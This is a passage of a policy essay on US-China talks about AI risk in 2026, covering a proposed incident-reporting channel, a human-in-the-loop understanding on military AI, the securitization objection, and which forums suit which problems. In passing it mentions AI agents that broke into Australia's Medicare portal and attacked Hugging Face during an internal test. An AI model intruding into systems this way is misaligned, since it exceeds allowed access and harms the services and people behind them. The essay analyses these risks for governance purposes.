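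Different names need not cause trouble if both sides know what they cover. The American term "super intelligence" (SI) includes even the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. If officials wrote a duty to report "serious SI incidents" and later took SI to mean only superintelligence in the older sense, the duty would not cover that break-in or almost any other incident to date. Beijing's term, "AI", avoids this problem, but it is broad enough to include spam filters.

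Analysts at CICIR, the Chinese state think tank, have proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. The naming dispute suggests that this would be useful, even if it seems minor compared with a limit on training. Negotiators could agree on what "loss of control" means without agreeing on how likely it is. They could start by asking which recent cases each government would have wanted to hear about.

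Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The incident channel was compatible with that goal, since warning about an accident does not slow anyone's research.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying Washington had established it "at President Donald Trump's direction". He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing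 advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Exchanging testing methods may be difficult because Bucknall and colleagues rate joint evaluations as one of the riskier areas for cooperation. Officials could reduce the risk by comparing views on when companies should test and who should see the results, without sharing the tests.

It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. Talks were still due on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, before the summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) says the American officials raised farm purchases and rare earths afterwards, but it mentions no results on AI. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,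 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue either.

According to Bessent, the summit did produce an understanding about military AI. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI. In the same interview, described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

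The two versions would have different effects. If humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, a missile defence battery that fires automatically at incoming rockets might break the rule. If the rule covers only major operations, the battery would be allowed, but so would a drone that picks its own targets in a small battle. A cyberattack on a warning satellite might or might not count as major. If it did, the understanding would require a person to initiate it, which is part of what Sisson proposed.

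"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers both a general who spends thirty seconds approving a plan drawn up by software and one who spends a day checking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian systems, but it does not mention military operations, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own view rather than a joint commitment. If an American diplomat later accused China of breaking the agreement, Chinese officials could answer that their government had never published one.

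Bessent insisted that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Washington was therefore trying to limit China's frontier development while negotiating about accidents and military use. It imposed these export controls without asking for Beijing's consent or offering to limit its own companies in return.

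### A nuclear declaration without AI

Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. In their declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they committed to maintaining strategic stability and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

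The omission of AI from the declaration, the only text that dealt with nuclear risk, is informative because Xi raised the subject with Trump in a separate meeting on the same day. But it does not show that the leaders considered AI for the nuclear dialogue and rejected it. The declaration has only four short points, two of which concern the supply of petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. Its nuclear commitment does not specify officials, a date or an agenda, so the three governments could still add AI when they decide what to discuss.

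The three governments may struggle to agree even on warheads. Trump wants a new arms treaty that includes China, which has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the Shenzhen summit, argued that progress would require sustained dialogue among diplomatic, political and military experts, and that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start such talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but the published text contains no such directives.

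Xi also called for open channels of communication and mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict. He was speaking about relations among the three powers in general, but an AI agent breaking into a sensitive network would be a good example of such friction.

Russia is included in the promised nuclear dialogue but not in the AI dialogue. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and is not among the leaders in frontier AI, so it may have particular reason to fear that another country's AI will threaten its nuclear forces. The United States and China could agree on a full set of rules for AI incidents without reassuring Russia, which might be the country most alarmed by such an incident.

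### Who runs the dialogue and the channel

The choice of officials gives some indication of what the governments expect from the dialogue. Security officials and diplomats led the American side at Geneva in 2024. In 2026 it has been led by the treasury secretary, who also negotiates with He Lifeng over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. The public accounts of the 2026 talks do not mention defence or nuclear officials taking part.

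The US Treasury can impose financial sanctions, for instance on a company that sells a dangerous model to a criminal group. Bessent has dealt directly with the main AI companies and is close to the president. He also has a regular counterpart in Beijing, which matters because other channels between the two countries have closed. But he can only announce a rule about military operations, not order anyone to carry it out, because the Treasury does not command hackers or missile crews.

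Combining AI with trade has similar benefits and drawbacks. Officials who meet often about tariffs can keep talking about AI even when neither side has much to offer on it. But they may be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, and a quarrel over chips could delay work on AI accidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new American chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improvement in relations. The trade truce between the two countries expires by 10 January 2027.

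Much about the incident channel is still undecided, or at least unpublished. Bessent says that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not said which incidents are serious enough to warrant an alert. Paul Triolo expects these incidents to include unauthorized access to websites, while Kyle Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm.

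The two men are mostly predicting what the governments will do, and either threshold could be sensible. But a channel meant to prevent a crisis also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on damage. An agent that entered a missile warning network and left without causing physical or economic harm could still alarm a government more than a hospital outage would. The 1971 accidents agreement avoided this problem by requiring the parties to report interference with warning systems whether or not it caused damage. Negotiators could copy that approach by listing the networks that matter most, though only by category, since a detailed list would help hackers choose targets.

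A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, even though the line between them was working. An AI channel could fail in the same way if Chinese officials thought that accepting an alert would mean accepting the American explanation, or if they needed a senior leader's permission to reply. A rule that the recipient must acknowledge every message within an hour, without having to comment on it, would prevent some of these failures.

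An alert could also go to the wrong people first, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. If the American end of the new channel is in the Treasury, the Treasury would have to pass a Chinese warning about an agent in a military network to the Pentagon before anyone could act on it, then relay the answer to China. Jiang's proposed military hotline would be quicker in such a case. The two governments could have both, with the civilian channel handling ordinary break-ins, as long as each side knew in advance which one to use.

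## The objection that security framing makes the danger worse

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed AI mostly alongside trade. If they moved it to strategic stability talks about missiles and warheads, each government might see AI more as a weapon and race harder to build it, which would make the rivalry less stable.

### How a subject becomes a security issue

This worry comes from an international relations theory. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a subject becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as one, a process they called securitization. A speaker, usually a leader or official, claims that the survival of the state, or of something else people value, is under threat. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify measures outside normal politics, such as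 secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules.

Officials can also reject warnings framed around security. According to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Warnings about China were more successful a few years later. In 2021 the commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

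Politicians no longer have to argue that certain subjects are urgent, because mentioning them implies it. Buzan and his co-authors give the examples of defence and, in the Netherlands, dikes. The same is true of nuclear weapons, so the choice of agenda might matter. An official who places large training runs on a nuclear agenda implies that national survival is at stake without having to show it.

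Desecuritization means returning a subject to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it and weigh its drawbacks. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred this because they saw security measures as a sign that normal politics had failed.

A critic of securitization may accept the forecast that frontier AI will be dangerous and object to the response, so showing that the danger is real does not answer the objection. An epidemic, for example, can be as dangerous as the government says and still get worse if the army takes charge and forbids doctors to publish case numbers. The claim that AGI is decades away and the alarm is overblown is a different objection, because it disputes the forecast.

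### The self-fulfilling race

Applied to strategic stability talks, the objection has four steps:

1. Calling frontier AI a strategic stability issue presents it as a weapon.
2. This strengthens the belief that AI is a race in which the winner takes everything.
3. That belief leads to secrecy, military control and weaker safety rules.
4. The talks therefore help to cause the dangerous race they were meant to prevent.

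Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and counted cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to argue that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

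Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, returned to the subject in an essay called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In his view, the fiction is about China's intentions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes another passage, in which he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

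Repeating the claim that rivals are racing to build AI could make it true, but repeating claims about what AI can do would not. If Washington speeds up because it believes that Beijing is racing, Beijing may start racing in response. But if AI cannot find well-hidden submarines, believing that it can will not help anyone find them.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival can contribute to an arms race. American politicians and Air Force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. The United States built a large force partly in response, and kept building after satellite photographs had disproved the claim. Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. Acton attributes the Soviet build-up that began in 1962 partly to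 fear of an American attack.

The Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Its contributors think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can bring about the race it describes, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

### Whether the label turns AI into a weapon

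The best study of how official language connects AI with strategic stability is about military AI. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) takes a constructivist approach, treating threats as partly a product of what governments believe about each other. The US government, for example, worries much more about a few dozen North Korean warheads than about more than 200 British ones. Nadibaidze and Miotto examined official American statements from 2014 to 2023 and Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. They found that each government had constructed a threat out of the other's perceived AI capabilities, and that the statements contributed to a cycle of misperception.

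This gives the objection some support, because it suggests that officials fit AI into the fears they already have. But armed forces already use military AI in or alongside weapons, so nobody had to relabel it as a security issue. Official statements are also weak evidence about causes, because they may have changed policy or only expressed fears that officials would have acted on anyway.

For frontier AI, the strength of this objection depends largely on the agenda item. A rule against AI agents entering missile warning networks treats the agents as a hazard to those networks. Nuclear negotiators have discussed hotlines and accidents for decades without treating hotlines as weapons. But a limit on training runs, negotiated alongside a limit on warheads, would encourage officials to count data centres as they count missiles. MAIM goes further towards treating AI as a weapon, because it starts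 from the claim that a rival's AI model could give that rival dominance.

Persuading leaders that superintelligence would be decisive could itself be dangerous. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. Such leaders may neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war over it. A diplomat who overcame a rival's scepticism would remove that protection against war.

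### Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

American official language fits the objection well. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, in which it called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

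But these officials differ on what the race is. The commission meant a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. A race for customers need not have a permanent winner, since customers can switch.

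American actions have been mixed too. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner of the AI race to dominate the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. Washington then tightened the rules again in November 2026.

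The case that China is not racing to AGI rests largely on the country's published plans. Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described the race to AGI as one between American companies.

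The latest Chinese policy complicates this a little. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". AGI is now part of national policy, but the wording commits the government to very little. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic. By May 2026 the government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which is necessary for any serious state-led effort, according to Transformer.

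This evidence has limits. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, though a large one would need chips and electricity that foreign intelligence agencies might notice. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. China's priorities may also partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, Beijing might become more ambitious once its companies have enough chips.

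Much of the published argument also comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article, so these sources are less independent than they look. But others have reached similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable at the US Capitol where panellists cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetric race. Scepticism about a "Manhattan Project for AI" also came up repeatedly. Mazarr sees no sign that either government yet believes AI will soon bring a sudden, decisive advantage.

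On balance, China seems to be competing hard in AI without sprinting to AGI. This makes the objection more serious, because talks that started a sprint would do more harm than talks that failed to slow one already under way.

### Whether race talk weakens safety

Competition with China has become a standard argument against AI regulation in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the arms-race framing for a "deregulation sacrifice" in domestic policy. It cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

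It is harder to show that the argument changed anything. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it applied only to the largest models. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order. R1 could not have prompted the decision, so in this case competition with China was at least partly a justification after the fact.

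There is less evidence so far of secrecy and military control. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But private companies still build the frontier models and decide when to release them.

The Cold War better illustrates how military control could affect safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. After anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders might find it just as hard to learn of an accident in a secret military AI programme.

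Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published its Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained about the plan's first line, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how talk of a race in one country could weaken caution in another.

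### Whether talks would make it worse

None of these examples came from nuclear diplomacy. The race story spread through speeches, lobbying and government plans, mostly before the two governments began regular talks on AI. Supporters of talks can therefore reply that keeping frontier AI off a nuclear agenda would not return it to ordinary politics, and that diplomats could at least temper the story. For example, an American official might learn in private that Beijing means something modest by "general artificial intelligence". McNamara's regret about the missile gap suggests that better knowledge of a rival's plans can prevent some unnecessary weapons building.

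Strategic stability talks would not be the original cause of an AI race, but they could still make one worse. The existing AI dialogue might correct the same false beliefs that those talks would address, without being presented as nuclear diplomacy. Much of the current discussion of a race is about markets and technology standards, and moving AI into nuclear talks could make it about survival.

Talks could still reduce the danger of war even if the objection is right about every step. Suppose that without talks there is a 50% chance of an all-out race and a 10% chance that such a race leads to war. The chance of war by this route is then 5%. If talks raise the chance of a race to 55% but lower the chance that it leads to war to 8%, the total falls to 4.4%. If they instead raise the chance of a race to 65%, the total rises to 5.2%. In both cases, the higher chance of a race would also increase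 the danger of losing control of AI. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the example shows only that the size of each effect matters.

Arms control has also calmed rivalries that were more dangerous than this one. In a 1995 essay, Wæver himself interpreted détente between East and West in Europe as a form of desecuritization, in which governments negotiated limits on their use of security language. Nadibaidze and Miotto suggested that confidence-building measures could reduce the misperceptions they found, though they doubted that the competitive cycle would improve after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their study therefore supports both the claim that official language can feed rivalry and the case for talking to the rival about it.

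Arms control negotiations can also give governments a reason to build more weapons. During the SALT negotiations, Henry Kissinger backed a new American cruise missile partly as a bargaining chip, and the Pentagon then became reluctant to give it up. A government that expected negotiations on computing power might similarly build a huge data centre to have something to trade. Security talks could also make AI seem more like a weapon, because it is used mostly for civilian purposes. Nuclear talks did not carry this risk, since missiles were already seen as weapons.

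Another reply is that economic and technical officials may be unable to get leaders to act, whereas presidents take nuclear risks seriously. The events of 2026 offer little support for this. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and Shenzhen while the US Treasury led the American side of the dialogue, and their joint nuclear declaration with Putin did not mention AI. The reply would be more persuasive if leaders lost interest in AI after settling their trade disputes.

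Governments also have some choice in how they present the issue. Mazarr treats AI as a security problem, but his strategy relies mainly on making society more resilient, along with restraint and promises not to attack. Governments could treat AI agents in nuclear networks, or the spread of models that help people make biological weapons, as security matters and leave the rest of AI to ordinary regulation. The objection is much weaker against that kind of agenda than against one that starts with who will reach superintelligence first.

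### What would settle the disagreement

If the objection is right, putting frontier AI on a nuclear agenda would lead governments to keep more of their AI research secret and give military agencies more control over it, and officials would cite the talks when arguing against safety rules. China might turn AGI from a cautious phrase in a plan into a funded national target and gather computing power to pursue it. If the supporters of talks are right, each government would estimate the other's plans more accurately, and officials would find it harder to use the other side as a reason to cut corners.

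A rise in tension after talks would be weak evidence that the talks caused it. Governments tend to open talks when they are already worried, and whatever led to the talks could also raise tension afterwards. Internal records of what officials believed before and after a meeting would be much better evidence, but governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

Researchers could get a partial answer sooner by showing legislators and officials the same proposal for reporting escaped AI agents. They would tell half the participants that it was meant for strategic stability talks and the other half that it was meant for a general dialogue on AI, then ask both groups about secrecy, military funding and safety rules. If the answers hardly differed, the label would probably matter less than critics fear. The experiment would have to include Chinese officials to test whether the label alarms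 a rival, and Beijing might not allow that.

If Washington and Beijing later add an AI item to the nuclear dialogue that they and Moscow promised in Shenzhen, researchers could compare how officials and state media describe the same risk there and in the present dialogue. They could also check whether changes in language came before changes in budgets and secrecy rules, as the objection predicts, or only after them.

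## Whether strategic stability talks are the right forum

Even if the nuclear label did no harm, nuclear talks might be a poor place to discuss AI. Governments that agreed to discuss it would have to decide which officials to send, which countries to invite, and what else to negotiate in the same talks.

### What nuclear officials could contribute

Nuclear negotiators have dealt with problems that few AI engineers have faced. They have had to warn a rival about an accident without seeming to deceive it, design inspections that show a missile's type but not its inner workings, and decide whether odd evidence points to cheating or a mistake. An agreement on AI would raise similar problems.

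Washington and Moscow can also still exchange official notifications at any hour over secure links between the centres they set up under a 1987 agreement. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A limited channel can therefore keep working after wider negotiations stop. But most AI alerts would probably pass between Washington and Beijing, which these centres do not connect.

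AI seems to get leaders' attention without a nuclear forum, although supporters also expect such a forum to attract it. On 20 November 2026, Trump announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The three-way meeting on nuclear weapons the day before had produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

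Nuclear talks are most useful where AI touches nuclear forces directly. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They assume it mostly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and is not involved in targeting or launch decisions. Because these systems are secret, only the officials who run them could tell a rival whether that is true.

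### Nuclear arsenals and computing power

The countries with the most nuclear weapons are not the ones with the most AI. The table uses Kristensen and Korda's estimates of usable warheads in January 2026, which exclude retired ones. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 9,745 and the combined American and Russian share at 83%, so the table's American figure is the combined figure minus Russia's. The computing shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where AI computing power has gone since 2022.

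| Country | Usable warheads | Share of warheads | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | 38% | 72% |
| Russia | about 4,400 | 45% | part of the 18% below |
| China | about 620 | 6% | about 10% |
| All others | about 1,000 | 11% | about 18%, including Russia |

The computing shares depend on the method. An earlier Epoch AI count of large chip clusters in May 2025 put China's share at 15%. Both measures cover AI computing in general, and frontier training is even more concentrated. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China have nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

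Russia has as much to give up as the United States in talks on warheads, but almost nothing in talks on training runs. It could therefore demand the strictest limits, or withhold its consent until it got something on missile defence. But Russia has 4,400 warheads and fears American hackers, and leaving it out of the talks would do nothing to ease that fear.

Several countries that matter for AI would not take part in strategic stability talks. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Beijing would never accept Taiwan as a party. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and the Gulf states host data centres. The companies that build the models would also be absent.

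The 18% of computing power outside the United States and China is nearly twice China's share. An agreement among the three largest nuclear powers would miss most of it, and a company facing a cap at home might train its next model abroad. But American law could apply to some of what is overseas, since five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. If he enforces that, an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover more of the world's computing power, and adding Russia would not help much with the rest.

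### Geneva and "chips for safety"

Adding AI specialists to a nuclear delegation would help little if the two sides came to discuss different things. In a Carnegie Endowment essay, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames this mismatch for the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI's most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

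In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the same mismatch but say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The Chinese delegation included the science ministry and the internet regulator, so a lack of technical knowledge was probably not the main problem. American analysts still disagree about the subject of the meeting, which gives some support to Singer's explanation.

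The phrase "strategic stability" would add to the confusion. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Xi again spoke there of building a relationship "of strategic stability" with the United States. He meant the relationship as a whole, so a Chinese delegation invited to strategic stability talks on AI could reasonably bring complaints about chips and Taiwan.

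Singer also rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen its controls on advanced AI chips in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. He does not explain why, but there are good reasons. Once the chips were delivered, China could use them for years, but it could drop the safety measures at any time. A government that expected to be rewarded for taking precautions would also have a reason to delay them, even if they protected its own people.

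Chips may be worth less in such a bargain than Washington assumes. Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country explains its precautions to the other but adopts none in exchange for a concession. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted that policy anyway and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

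This suits precautions that a country would take alone, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but not an agreement to slow down, in which each side's promise must depend on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander object that such an agreement would be arms control, which is true, but their own approach offers no way to slow a race.

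McGuire agrees with them that the talks should leave out export controls. That seems realistic for talks on accidents, but much less realistic for talks on the pace of development. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and it would be agreeing to a limit while American controls kept it behind. It would almost certainly ask for chips in return. Governments that want progress on accidents therefore have good reason to discuss accidents separately from limits on development.

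### How nuclear disputes could hold up AI

Putting AI on a nuclear agenda would expose it to the political disputes that interrupt nuclear talks. The United States suspended its dialogue with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and China halted its consultations with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan. If either set of talks had also handled warnings about runaway AI agents, that work would probably have stopped too.

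The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has the same weakness. It has no timetable, and China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). This dispute could last for years. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). If an AI agreement had to wait for a settlement on warheads, developers might release several more generations of models first.

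Adding AI could also make the nuclear talks harder. The end of New START removed the declarations that provided official data on American and Russian forces. Officials have to replace that data while arguing about China's new missile silos and the Golden Dome missile defence plan. Another subject would give each government one more reason to refuse a deal. For example, if talks on warheads had a 30% chance of success and talks on AI accidents a 60% chance, a package that required both would have an 18% chance, assuming the two were independent.

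Negotiating over AI and nuclear weapons together can sometimes help, because a government that gains little on warheads might accept a deal that also gave it something on AI. But this works only if the governments want to trade concessions, and both sides benefit from warnings about accidents without any trade.

Trade disputes can also delay talks on AI, so moving AI out of nuclear talks would protect it from delay only if the AI talks had their own officials and calendar. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for talks on nuclear accidents during the SALT negotiations.

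### Three other forums

Governments could instead use unofficial meetings of experts, a UN or other multilateral process, or a separate American-Chinese dialogue on AI like the one that began in 2026. The table compares these options on the points where nuclear talks do badly.

| Forum | Are the right countries there? | Technical knowledge | Power to commit governments | Exposure to other disputes |
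|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral AI dialogue | The two AI leaders, but not Russia or chipmaking states | Depends on the delegations | High | High, especially to trade and Taiwan |
| UN or multilateral process | Nearly all | Uneven | Low if a major power objects | High, though one quarrel rarely ends it |
| Unofficial expert meetings | Whoever accepts the invitation | High | None | Fairly low |

A bilateral dialogue can achieve the most, but who attends will largely determine whether it does. MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. They want the United States to send someone of equal rank, along with technical experts to keep the meeting from becoming another general argument about US-China relations. They prefer regular contact between specialists to occasional summits.

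Singer proposes that these specialists start with how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks China is more prepared for this than it was in 2024, because a Shanghai laboratory has since developed its own tests, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Officials could compare ways of organizing "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialized knowledge of fields such as biology.

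Multilateral bodies are better at setting rules that every country needs to follow. Singer gives the example of physical security at biological laboratories, where precautions in only two countries would leave laboratories elsewhere open to theft. The UN can also take up subjects that the great powers have left out of their own agreements. Kristensen and Korda note that the General Assembly has adopted its first resolution on the risks of putting AI into NC3. But such resolutions are not binding, and China and the United States disagree about how large a role the UN should have. Large forums can also be slow. The last three review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document.

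Smaller groups move faster but tend to leave out rivals. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024 on ways to test advanced models, does not include China. The United States therefore cannot learn China's intentions through the network, even if it develops good tests.

Experts outside government can draft proposals that governments are not ready to make. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, published a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks. According to GCSP, the compact focuses on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations whose abilities also go well beyond those of earlier models. Developers would test these models before release and report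 serious incidents within about 72 hours.

The compact builds on rules that several countries already have or are considering. South Korea and China, for instance, use thresholds near 10^26 operations, and New York's law has a reporting window of about 72 hours. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but similar domestic rules are not an agreement between rivals. A country can require its own companies to report accidents and still tell foreign governments nothing. GCSP also says that nobody disputes the four risks, but calls the last one the most debated.

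Testing before release would also leave a gap, because companies use models they have not released. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. A compact meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover those models too.

### Which problem should go to which forum

Intrusions into NC3 belong in strategic stability talks because Russia has to take part, and because military and intelligence officials would have to carry out any pledge. Until the dialogue promised in Shenzhen begins, governments could use whatever military channels they have. They would not need to agree on warheads first, because a promise to stay out of command networks does not depend on how many missiles each side owns.

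Two groups of officials should address fears of a preventive attack. Nuclear officials should negotiate any promise not to attack data centres, because it concerns armed forces and breaking it could lead to nuclear war. But they are poorly placed to judge whether a rival is close to a decisive system, which is a technical question. Officials in the AI dialogue could supply evidence on that, such as records of safety tests or notice of large training runs. Limiting the nuclear discussion to assurances against attack would also make it less likely to turn into an argument about who is winning.

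Most AI incidents should go through the new bilateral AI channel, with a direct military line for any that reach warning or command networks. Russia is not part of the new channel, but Washington and Moscow could add AI intrusions to the notifications their existing centres handle.

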